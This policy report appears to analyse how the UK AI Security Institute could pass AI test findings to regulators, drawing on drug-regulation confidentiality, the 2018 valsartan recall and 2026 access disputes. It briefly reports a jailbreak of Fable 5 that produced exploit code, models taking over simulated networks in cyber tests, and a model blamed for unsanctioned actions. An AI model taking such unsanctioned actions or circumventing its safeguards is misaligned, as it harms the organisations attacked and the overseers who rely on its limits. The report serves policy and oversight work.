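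These promises are not enough on their own. Pink Sheet's *Confidential Information Release May Require Written Authorization* reported that the FDA must also meet one of three further conditions. The first is that the company consents. The second is that the FDA decides disclosure would serve public health, for example because the foreign authority has relevant information or can act faster. The third covers foreign scientists working on the FDA's premises. A company therefore has no general veto, except over trade secrets. The FDA may give commercial information to international organisations only if the company consents.

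The FDA can also commission individual state officials to receive its information, including trade secrets. *Confidentiality*, a chapter of the FDA's procedures manual, requires these officials to acknowledge in writing that an unauthorised disclosure may be a crime. The FDA should mark what it sends them as non-public and address the envelope only to the named official.

The same rules cover AI products that count as medical devices. If the maker of a diagnostic assistant describes a secret training method in its application, the FDA cannot pass the method to CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, without the maker's consent. With a written agreement, it could tell CAISI how often the assistant failed. A finding that CAISI volunteers to the FDA has less protection. It probably falls outside section 301(j), because the FDA did not acquire it through one of the powers listed there,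 but the Trade Secrets Act would still apply.

### Europe and the 2017 agreement on inspection reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates the EU's national medicines authorities and assesses many new medicines. The EU treaties bind its staff to secrecy, even after they leave. EMA has standing confidentiality arrangements with several foreign authorities, including those of the United States, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Australia. These let EMA and each authority discuss applications, inspections and safety concerns before and after a medicine is approved. EMA can also make an ad hoc arrangement to deal with a specific problem.

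For years, the FDA had to black out trade secrets in inspection reports before sending them to Europe. This was a serious gap in the arrangement with the United States, because it is hard to judge a criticism of a manufacturing process without knowing what the process is.

In 2012, Congress allowed the FDA to share trade secrets with foreign governments that have the legal authority and a demonstrated ability to protect them. The foreign government must promise to keep them secret until the company consents or the United States declares a relevant public health emergency. The foreign government may use inspection information only for civil regulatory purposes, not for criminal prosecution. The FDA can share other trade secrets only for an investigation, or to prompt one, and only if it has reasonable grounds to think that a drug will probably cause serious harm or death.

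In August 2017 the FDA, EMA and the European Commission signed a commitment that allowed the FDA to send Europe unredacted inspection reports. The commitment also supported a wider agreement under which each side relies on the other's factory inspections instead of repeating them.

### The MHRA's gateways since Brexit

Until the end of 2020 the MHRA received information as a member of the EU network. It now shares information with EMA as an outside authority. British law makes it an offence to reveal a trade secret learned while inspecting a medicines factory, unless the official does so in the course of duty. The main routes for sharing are:

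- The trade agreement between the UK and the EU provides for the exchange of official documents about factory inspections.
- The Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 provides for disclosure abroad to carry out international agreements on medicines. Section 39 covers medical devices, and lets the government disclose information for listed purposes such as warning the public.
- The Access Consortium lets the MHRA share the work of assessing an application with the authorities of Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland.
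- Under the International Recognition Procedure, which began in January 2024, the MHRA can rely on another trusted authority's approval of a medicine. The company has to supply that authority's assessment report.

The recognition procedure largely avoids the problem of confidentiality, because the company itself hands over the document. If a company wants to sell a medication assistant built on a frontier model, the MHRA could similarly ask it to get the developer's permission for AISI to send the MHRA the relevant findings. A small company may have little influence over OpenAI or Google, but a developer that wanted to sell to healthcare companies would have a commercial reason to agree.

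### Approval files, inspection reports and safety reports

Medicines authorities exchange three main kinds of information, and they treat each differently.

| | Approval files | Inspection reports | Safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Manufacturing methods, trial results, quality tests | Faults found at a factory | Suspected harm to patients |
| Who supplies them | The company applying for approval | The authority's inspectors | Companies, doctors and patients |
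| Most sensitive part | The manufacturing method | The process criticised | Patients' identities |
| Usual reason to share | Two authorities are assessing the same medicine | Two authorities rely on the same factory | Patients elsewhere may face the same danger |
| Deadline | The timetable for the application | Depends on the agreement | Set by law for companies, according to severity |

Approval files often contain information that must be kept from the applicant too. A company that makes pills may buy the active ingredient from a supplier that won't reveal its full process. In Europe, the supplier can split its file, giving one part to the pill maker and the confidential part only to the regulator. The supplier can also get a certificate of quality from the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines (EDQM), a Council of Europe body that assesses the process in confidence.

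A company that builds a medical device on someone else's AI model has the same difficulty. The model's developer could give the MHRA a confidential file and the device maker a shorter one. But the device maker would then be responsible for a product it only partly understood.

Safety reports move fastest because the law sets a deadline for them. In the United States, a company must report a suspected reaction to a marketed drug within 15 calendar days if the reaction is both serious and unexpected. A reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, puts someone in hospital, or does certain other grave harm such as lasting disability. It is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. The 15 days start when the company first receives the information, before it has investigated.

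The company does not have to believe that the drug caused the reaction, and its report is not an admission that it did. During a clinical trial, the limit falls to seven days for an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction. The EU and the UK require companies to report all serious suspected reactions to marketed medicines within 15 days, even expected ones, and non-serious ones within 90 days. EU rules for medical devices allow two days for reporting a serious threat to public health, ten for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in someone's health, and 15 for other serious incidents.

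EU authorities read reports on medicines in a shared database, EudraVigilance, so nobody has to decide each time whether to tell another country about a case. AISI's contacts with regulators depend on someone deciding each time whether to share a finding.

These deadlines work best for harm that a doctor can see. They help little when a medicine slightly raises the risk of a cancer that may appear decades later, because nobody can tell which patients it harmed. Authorities then depend on factory inspections, laboratory tests and companies' reports of quality defects, as they did with valsartan.

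### The valsartan contamination of 2018

Valsartan is a common medicine for high blood pressure and heart failure. Many companies bought its active ingredient from Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical (ZHP) in Linhai, China. In November 2011, ZHP approved a new process meant to increase output and cut costs. The process used sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover chemical, but under some conditions the nitrite reacted with a breakdown product of the solvent to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in humans.

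Edney's *Please pay attention* (2022) reports that the drug company Novartis found NDMA in June 2018 during routine testing of ingredients from ZHP. FDA's warning letter, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018), dates a customer's complaint to 6 June. It doesn't name the customer, which may have been Novartis.

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 June | A customer complains to ZHP about an unknown substance, which proves to be NDMA |
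| 19 June | Prinston, an American maker of valsartan pills, tells the FDA |
| 25 June | EMA learns that ZHP has been notifying its customers |
| 26 June | EMA alerts national authorities through the EU's rapid alert network |
| 28 June | The EU passes the case to its network for major incidents |
| 5 July | EMA opens a formal review and tells the public, while national authorities recall pills |
| 13 July | The FDA announces recalls by three companies |
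| 20 August | Torrent, another company that used ZHP's ingredient, begins a recall in the United States |
| 28 September | The FDA bars imports of ZHP's ingredients and of medicines made with them |

In Britain, the MHRA advised pharmacies to return all valsartan medicines from Dexcel and Accord, according to PharmaTimes' *Europe recalling some valsartan meds on safety fears*.

Once EMA knew of the problem, the European network moved quickly, alerting national authorities in one day and opening a formal review in ten. But EMA learned of it 19 days after the complaint and six days after the FDA did. It is unclear who told EMA. In *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation*, FDA leaders Gottlieb and Woodcock wrote that soon after starting their own investigation they learned that a foreign regulator was also reviewing the medicines. This suggests that the two investigations began separately,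 although the 2017 agreement, which permitted sharing but did not ensure it, was already in force.

The authorities then had to find out which pills contained the ingredient. According to *Incident Management* (O'Donnell, 2019), which presents the European regulators' view, those regulators had no central database linking ingredient makers to finished medicines, and companies could not readily say which batch of ingredient had gone into which batch of pills. The FDA identified four companies that used ZHP's valsartan in the United States, and 13 other ingredient makers whose products it had to check.

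This work took most of the 24 days between Prinston's report and the first American recalls, and it led to mistakes. On 24 July the FDA published a list of unaffected products, but three days later it had to remove several repackaging companies from the list, according to FDA (2018). Announcing a recall quickly was also risky, because patients who heard of it and stopped taking their pills could have a stroke. The FDA judged that stopping was more dangerous than taking the contaminated pills until a replacement was available.

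Authorities exchanged test results, inspection findings, explanations of the cause and recall plans. The confidential files were especially useful because they showed EDQM how different suppliers made their ingredients, so it could identify other medicines whose chemistry might produce the same impurity. O'Donnell called this work pivotal to national authorities' decisions. EDQM (2020) reported sharing test results and manufacturers' data under confidentiality agreements with authorities including those of the United States, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Taiwan.

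Some of the agreements were not in place when the crisis began, so EMA had to make ad hoc arrangements with authorities such as those of South Korea and Taiwan (Spinei, *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities*, 2019). A permanent international steering group followed only in 2019. EMA also set up a group in which regulators could show one another press releases before publication (EMA, *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines*, 2025).

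O'Donnell considered the response effective and proportionate to the risk. That is a fair judgement of what happened after June 2018, though it comes from the regulators' side. The longest delay came before then, when patients may have been taking contaminated pills for about six years without any authority knowing.

The FDA had already criticised the factory after inspections in November 2016 and May 2017, but released the reports only in August 2018, according to *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* (Brennan, 2018). In 2017 the factory had blamed failed tests on "ghost peaks" (unexplained marks on a test chart) and retested batches until they passed, according to *FDA found big problems a year ago at Chinese plant* (Fierce Pharma). In its *Update on Valsartan API*, Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical (ZHP) replied that neither inspection had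 revealed the impurity and that the FDA had closed both.

ZHP was right about that, so sending the reports to Europe would not have revealed the NDMA. It might have led a European authority to inspect the factory sooner, but the inspectors would have needed to know what to look for. Gottlieb and Woodcock argued that an inspection could not have found the problem, because nobody expected NDMA, so nobody tested for it. The FDA's warning letter three months later was harsher on the company, which had noticed an unidentified peak where NDMA would appear and dismissed it as noise. Test charts from 2012 already showed such a peak.

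In July 2017 a ZHP scientist, Jinsheng Lin, had also emailed managers about another heart drug. Edney reports that Lin mentioned the NDMA that occurs in valsartan when sodium nitrite is used, and asked the company's leaders to pay attention. A lawyer for ZHP said the company could not have known from the email alone that its process would form a carcinogen, and noted that the email was difficult to translate from Chinese. But the email is strong evidence that someone at ZHP understood the danger about a year before the recalls. A gateway between regulators could not have helped while the email stayed inside the company.

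### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

Drug companies give regulators confidential information because they cannot sell a medicine without approval. The FDA can also punish a company that fails to meet its standards, as it did when it blocked ZHP's imports. AISI has no such power over AI developers, which can refuse a test and still release their models.

European drug industry groups supported information sharing between regulators when EMA asked for comments on the lessons of the valsartan case. In EMA's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020), the association of self-care medicine companies backed exchanges of sensitive information between authorities that had confidentiality agreements. The main federation of drug companies called such cooperation a positive aspect of the case. Their support is less encouraging for AI testing because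 drug companies already have to satisfy each authority separately, so they lose little from sharing and may avoid repeated inspections. An AI developer that lets AISI inform the MHRA may be giving the MHRA something it could not otherwise get.

A medicine is also easier to identify than a model. It has an approved composition, a label and batch numbers, so an authority can recall the affected batches and leave the rest on sale. A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing its name, and a customer can alter its behaviour with new instructions. Medicines can also change under the same name, as valsartan did when ZHP adopted a new process, but regulators could detect that change by testing stored pills. A regulator that receives a finding about last month's version of a chatbot may no longer be able to run that version.

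Measures of harm are far better established for medicines than for AI models. Regulators could calculate a tolerable daily intake of NDMA, 96 nanograms, and compare each pill with it, but their estimates of the risk still differed. The FDA calculated that taking the highest dose for four years might cause one extra cancer among 8,000 people. EMA's worst case was higher, about one in 3,400, because it assumed longer exposure and included a second impurity. Both estimates were high enough to justify a recall, but low enough that the pills could be replaced gradually. There is no accepted limit at which the MHRA should act on a model that agrees too readily with a doctor's first guess.

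Publishing a test is also safer in medicine than in AI. In August 2018 the FDA posted its laboratory method for finding NDMA so that every manufacturer could use it. AISI could publish a test for sycophancy in the same way, but publishing a prompt that makes a model give instructions for a cyber-attack would help criminals as well as banks.

However, much of this system does not depend on compulsory approval, and the written commitments could work for AI testing findings almost unchanged. The model clause for testing agreements requires a regulator to promise secrecy. The regulator could also state which law lets it keep that promise and name the officials who will read the finding. AISI should collect these commitments in advance, because EMA's experience with South Korea and Taiwan shows that authorities otherwise end up negotiating them during an emergency.

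Medicines law also supports separating the developer's designs from the finding, as the model clause does. A developer's training method is like a medicine's manufacturing process, and AISI seldom needs to share it. The rate at which an AI model recommends a dangerous dose is like a medicine's side effect, and a regulator can use it without knowing how the developer built the model.

The valsartan case also supports giving AISI a list of the models that regulated products depend on, because the authorities lost time in 2018 working out which pills contained the contaminated ingredient. The list should record which version of the model each device runs.

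AISI could also adopt deadlines like those in medicines regulation, even before the law imposes any on developers. The model clause gives the developer five working days to comment but sets no deadline for AISI to send the finding. A testing agreement or a protocol with the regulator could add one that depends on severity. AISI might allow itself two days for a weakness that could kill patients already using a product, and 15 days for a serious weakness that has not yet reached the public. As with drug reactions, the deadline should run from when AISI first has credible evidence, because fully understanding a fault may take months. The first report would sometimes be wrong, so AISI would have to mark it as provisional and send a correction when it knew more.

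## Protecting developers' willingness to grant access

AISI lost early access to some American models in the autumn of 2026. This is the clearest recent case of a developer holding back access. The reported causes lie mostly in Washington, and none involves a medicines, banking, consumer or data regulator, so the case offers little evidence that sharing findings with these regulators would drive developers away.

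### The access dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Other outsiders did test the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes work by METR and by private firms that attacked the safeguards of Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. AISI also still had some access to unreleased models. That same week it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

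Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. It said that only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. This does not fully explain the exclusion. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI was able to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to selected American organisations.

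Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

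A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished testing it. But the administration had certainly been deciding which companies could use new models since at least July, as *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

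On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher attributes the change to lobbying by the British AI minister, Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1 it was at least 40 days, counting from the model's release. The reversal permits but does not require developers to share models with AISI.

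| Possible cause of the Mythos 5.1 refusal | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The White House request | A British official confirmed the request, and Butcher says it prompted the refusal | AISI tested Astra that same week |
| Protectionism among American developers | British officials raised this concern with the Financial Times | OpenAI was still cooperating |
| AISI's August report on the cyber tests | It blamed Mythos 5 for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions | It also named an OpenAI model, and OpenAI still gave AISI Astra |
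| Worry about the safety of outside cyber tests | Anthropic paused some of them after the July incident | Private firms still ran cyber tests on the same underlying model |
| Fear of sector regulators | None reported | AISI had visibly shared very little with them |

The White House request is the best supported of these causes, although Anthropic has not confirmed it. No source attributes the refusal to fear of sector regulators, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a developer had little reason to fear a channel that barely existed. The August report is a more uncomfortable possible cause for AISI. Only the timing links it to the refusal, but a company could reasonably hesitate to hand over a model weeks after reading such a report about the previous one.

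### The Fable 5 export controls of June 2026

Earlier that summer, a finding about an Anthropic model had reached the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, with severe consequences. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release on 9 June, found a way round its safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, who was leading the response to Anthropic's Mythos models because of the danger to the financial system.

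*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that by the following evening the Commerce Department had forbidden Anthropic to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national without approval. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

The two sides disagree about what led to this. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model (reported in Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had set a 90-minute deadline without earlier warning.

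Amazon's finding may have been minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. It adds that every other model Anthropic tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but at least one outsider took a similar view. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, called the government's response "way out of line" with it.

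The case is only a rough guide to what would happen if CAISI told the OCC about a weakness, because Amazon is not a testing body and Bessent does not run a sector regulator. It does show why a developer's lawyers may worry less about a fine than about an official who misjudges a finding and takes a product off the market. An OCC promise not to use the finding for enforcement would not have helped Anthropic, because the Commerce Department issued the order.

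On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to help the evaluators, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. This counts against the simplest version of the deterrence argument, in which punishment leads to less access. But the US government had just shown that it could shut down Anthropic's main products overnight, and AISI has no such power. If a finding from AISI led to a similar order in the UK, Anthropic could withhold its next model from AISI and still sell it in America.

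### A simple model of the developer's choice

A small calculation helps to separate the things a developer may fear. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose a developer grants access when the value of testing, V, is greater than the expected cost of sharing:

V > (a × p × F) + (n × q × L)

The first bracket is the expected cost of extra enforcement, where *a* is the chance of an adverse finding, *p* is the chance that sharing it brings a penalty the developer would otherwise have avoided, and *F* is the size of the penalty. The second bracket is the expected cost of leaks, where *n* is the number of recipients, *q* is the chance that each one leaks the finding, and *L* is the loss from a leak.

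Suppose testing is worth £2 million to the developer. There is a 30% chance of an adverse finding, and a 5% chance that sharing it then adds a £50 million penalty, so the expected penalty is 0.30 × 0.05 × £50 million, or £0.75 million. With one recipient, there is also a 1% chance of a leak that costs the developer £100 million, which adds £1 million. The total expected cost is £1.75 million, slightly less than testing is worth, so the developer agrees to grant access.

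| Arrangement | Expected penalty | Expected leak loss | Total | Does the developer agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recipient | £0.75m | £1.00m | £1.75m | Yes |
| Three recipients | £0.75m | £3.00m | £3.75m | No |
| Three recipients, no enforcement use | £0 | £3.00m | £3.00m | No |
| Three recipients, redacted finding | £0.75m | £0.60m | £1.35m | Yes |
| Three recipients, redacted, no enforcement use | £0 | £0.60m | £0.60m | Yes |

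The redacted finding leaves out enough detail to cut the loss from a leak to £20 million. (Adding up the three leak risks slightly overstates them, because a secret can leak only once. The exact total for three recipients is about £3.72 million.)

On these figures, redaction would persuade the developer to accept three recipients, but a bar on enforcement would not. With redaction, AISI could have up to six recipients before the cost passed £2 million, whereas without it even two would be too many. This favours trying redaction first, because it removes nothing that most regulators need, while a bar on enforcement takes away a power.

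Different figures would reverse the order. If the chance of an extra penalty were 20% instead of 5%, the expected penalty would be £3 million, and redaction alone would leave the total at £3.6 million. The developer would then refuse access unless the regulators also gave up enforcement. An official should therefore ask developers which cost worries them rather than assume it is the fine.

The model also assumes that only one of the three recipients can impose the penalty. This is often realistic, since the PRA and the MHRA can rarely penalise a developer, while the ICO and the CMA can do so more easily. The model leaves out the sales a developer may lose if the PRA warns banks about its AI model, and no limit on penalties would prevent that loss.

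The value of AISI's testing also depends on what other testers can do. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it told the public about tests by METR and private firms, so the £2 million should represent only the value AISI adds to those tests. AISI adds most where it knows things that private testers do not, for example from work with the intelligence agencies. The model also allows only for full access or none, although a developer can reduce access without ending it.

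### Four American use restrictions

Four American schemes in other industries have tried to encourage disclosure by limiting, in different ways, what the government may do with the information.

| Scheme | Who reports, and to whom | Main limit on use | What the limit does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (1976) | Pilots and other aviation workers, to NASA | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not use a report, or information derived from it, for enforcement | Accidents and crimes |
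| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | Hospitals and other providers, to approved patient safety organisations | Courts and regulators generally cannot obtain the protected reports and analysis | Patients' original records, and information that exists separately |
| Protected critical infrastructure information (2002) | Infrastructure companies, to the Department of Homeland Security | Nobody may use it directly in a civil case without the company's consent, and public records laws do not apply | Criminal cases, and facts obtained independently |
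| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Companies, to the federal government | No level of government may use the shared threat data to regulate a company's lawful activities | Certain serious crimes, and the drafting of cybersecurity rules |

NASA's scheme is the closest in structure to a channel from AISI to a regulator, because NASA has the technical staff but no power to punish pilots. The FAA started the scheme in 1975, but decided that pilots would speak more freely to someone else and handed it to NASA the next year. NASA removes names before it publishes or shares anything. If the FAA learns of a mistake by another route, a pilot who reported it within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, provided the mistake was not deliberate and the pilot had not broken the rules in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

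NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so many aviation workers clearly trust the arrangement, but we cannot tell from this how many would report without protection. Denmark offers a better comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment in most cases. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase is large, but Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. A company with a legal department may also behave differently from individual controllers who fear for their jobs.

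The Patient Safety Act protects organisations, which makes it more relevant to developers. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. But 14 years after Congress passed the law, hospitals were still unsure what it protected. There were also obstacles to reporting besides fear of lawsuits. An earlier study by the same office looked at patients who left hospital in October 2008, just before the first patient safety organisations began work. Hospitals' internal systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients, partly because staff did not realise they should report them.

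Companies were slow to use the scheme for critical infrastructure despite its strong legal protection, under which officials who leak the information can go to prison. By January 2006, almost two years after the scheme opened, companies had made only about 290 submissions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that companies wanted to know why the government needed the information, who would see it, and what they would gain. The scheme became more useful once the department offered companies free security assessments and protected the results. AISI already offers developers a similar benefit by helping them repair their safeguards.

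The 2015 Act has the most relevant wording, because it expressly stops regulators from using what companies volunteer, but its record gives little evidence that such wording is enough. According to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, the volume of threat data in the government's automated sharing service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and more than half the participants left. The legal protection did not change in those years. Much of the drop in data came from one federal agency that stopped contributing over security concerns about the service.

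The Act's status is also uncertain. It expired on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it that November, then extended it again in early 2026, to 30 September 2026. Anyone who plans to rely on it will need to check whether Congress has extended it since. Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected after it ends. A restriction on the use of AI findings should work the same way, because a developer cannot take back what it has disclosed.

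Environmental law provides a more direct test of how companies respond. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied which facilities did so. Facilities were more likely to report if they had legal immunity for what they disclosed, and also if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. Protection therefore seems to encourage disclosure, and it may work best when the company thinks the regulator could find the problem anyway. AISI's position is weaker because a developer that refuses a test faces no inspection instead.

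### Whether use restrictions protect wrongdoers

One objection is that a company can hide misconduct by putting the evidence into a protected channel. The Illinois authority that licenses pharmacists wanted Walgreens' reports of medication errors by three pharmacists it was investigating. In 2012 a state appeal court agreed that Walgreens could withhold the reports because it had prepared them for a patient safety organisation. Similarly, an AI developer whose engineers knew that a model gave dangerous advice about medicines could tell AISI and then argue that no regulator may use that fact against it.

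Supporters of use restrictions reply that the regulator can still get the facts elsewhere. The Illinois authority could examine prescriptions and question patients, because the Patient Safety Act does not cover original records. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court went further and held that the Act did not protect incident reports that state law already required hospitals to make. The infrastructure scheme preserves any authority's right to obtain the same information independently.

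This reply is convincing for the FTC, which can question a developer directly, but weak for the PRA, which usually cannot. If the PRA is barred from using AISI's finding about a cyber capability, it probably cannot get that information at all. The reply also fails when the evidence no longer exists. A pharmacist's prescriptions stay on file for years, but a developer might not keep the version of a model that was tested.

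A broad restriction can leave a regulator worse off than if it had never received the finding. The FAA may not use information derived from a report to NASA. Suppose the ICO accepted the same terms, read a finding about leaked customer records, and then served an information notice on the developer. The developer could argue that the notice was derived from the protected finding, and the ICO would have to prove that it would have served the notice anyway. To avoid this, a cautious ICO lawyer might advise colleagues not to read such findings.

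A better restriction would let the ICO use the finding to decide what to ask, but not as evidence for a penalty. The developer would still face some risk of a penalty. If the restriction halved the expected penalty in the invented example, sharing a redacted finding with three recipients would cost the developer about £0.98 million, well below the value of testing.

### Terms that suit AI findings

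The protection should depend on what the developer did. NASA's scheme excludes crimes, and the FAA's waiver of penalties excludes deliberate violations. Similarly, a developer would lose protection if it lied to the testers, hid a weakness it already knew about, or failed to repair a serious fault within an agreed time. A developer that learned of a fault from AISI and fixed it promptly would keep the protection. This also answers much of the objection about wrongdoing, because the companies that regulators most need to punish would not be protected.

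No restriction on penalties should prevent a regulator from protecting people. The MHRA must be able to take an unsafe medication assistant off the market, and the PRA must be able to tell banks to improve their defences, however much the developer loses in sales. The Patient Safety Act is a useful precedent because under it a hospital may give the FDA protected information about a product the FDA regulates.

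Public law also limits what British regulators can promise. An authority cannot sign away a discretion that Parliament gave it, so the ICO could not safely agree never to penalise a developer. It could more easily defend a promise about how it will handle one document, which could go in the schedule to the testing agreement. That promise would not bind a court, a private claimant or another ministry, so a developer that wants protection from all of them needs a statute.

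A shared severity scale would address the fear of overreaction that the June episode must have increased. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. AISI could attach scores like these to each finding, so that a regulator with no specialists could tell minor findings from urgent ones. AISI should decide the scores itself, because the scale will be used to assess products made by the companies drafting it.

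AISI should also keep records to check whether sharing findings affects access. For each model, it could note when the developer handed it over, how many working days the testers had, which safeguards the developer turned off, and any reason the developer gave for refusing. AISI could then start sharing with one regulator, preferably the PRA, which needs cyber findings and can seldom penalise a developer.

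Counting refusals would not quickly show whether sharing findings makes developers less willing to grant access. If developers normally refuse one test in ten and sharing doubles that rate, AISI would expect four refusals over 20 releases instead of two. But it would see four or more about 13% of the time even if sharing had no effect. Another intervention from the White House would make the count even harder to interpret. AISI would learn more by asking each company's negotiators what had changed and by watching for smaller signs, such as shorter access or new demands for secrecy.

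Developers also need evidence of how regulators treat findings. At present each company has to guess, and after June it may guess badly. AISI and the regulators could publish a yearly count of the findings sent, the kinds of action that followed and any leaks, without naming models. If a few years of these reports showed warnings and repairs but hardly any penalties, a company's lawyers could rely on that record more than on a promise.

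## Sending a finding and acting on it

Yearly figures on how regulators use findings could reassure developers, but a testing body has to send some findings first. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a procedure for sending them. The seven steps in this table would fit within the deadlines taken from medicines regulation, which are 15 days for a serious finding and two days for an emergency, counted from the first credible evidence.

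| Step | Who does it | Serious finding | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the result | Testers who did not run the first test | By day 4 | By day 1, with one repeat if possible |
| Grade its urgency | The testing body's duty officer | By day 4 | By day 1 |
| Remove exploit detail and trade secrets | An editor with security training | By day 6 | By day 2 |
| Notify the developer | The duty officer | On day 6, with five working days to comment | Within 24 hours of sending |
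| Send it to a named reader | The duty officer | By day 15 | By day 2 |
| Record what the regulator did | The named reader | Within 30 days of receipt | Within one working day |
| Report back | The named reader | After 30 days, and when the case closes | Weekly until the case closes |

### Confirming the result and grading its urgency

Testers should first decide what they are trying to confirm. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing how often it succeeds takes many more runs. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Both versions can clearly do it, but if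 they were equally good, the newer one would still finish at least this far ahead about 18% of the time by chance. The newer version also completed a second simulated network that no model had completed before, which is better evidence of progress.

The testers should also try the same task on an older model that anyone can use. If that model succeeds too, the finding may not be new. An early comparison might have calmed the dispute over Fable 5 in June. Mythos Preview met similar doubts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported that some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, and that some pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did as well on a range of cyber tests. But a bank supervisor should be more worried by such a match, because a second model with the same skills increases the danger to banks.

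How urgent a finding is depends on how long the recipient needs to prepare and how bad the harm could be. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 30 days, and banks need 45 days to change how they identify callers. The finding is already 15 days late when the testers make it. A finding is an emergency if serious harm could occur before the developer's notice period ends. It is serious if a regulator would have to change what it expects of firms or products. Other findings can wait for a quarterly briefing.

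### Removing detail and notifying the developer

The editor should be someone who did not run the test, because testers tend to find the method the most interesting part. For each sentence, the editor can ask whether it would save a competent attacker any time. A success rate rarely would, but the wording of a prompt or the order of the steps might. Writing two documents is safer than blacking out parts of one. These would be a short referral that would do little damage if it became public, and a technical annex that stays at AISI, where the regulator's specialist can read it.

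Once the developer knows about a weakness, it can warn its competitors, whose models may share it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded in 2023, runs a scheme for this. The forum's slides for a workshop in May, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list what the scheme covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks
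- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced cyber skills

Regulators should not rely on this scheme to inform them. It mainly connects the forum's member companies, and the forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

In its slides, the forum also warns against sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The forum represents developers, who benefit from both warnings, but the first is sound. If telling AISI about a fault counted as formally notifying the ICO, the developer's lawyers would want to check every message. Each referral should therefore state that it is not a statutory report by the developer. The second warning is less convincing in an emergency, because AISI can then send a provisional report.

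### The named reader and the record

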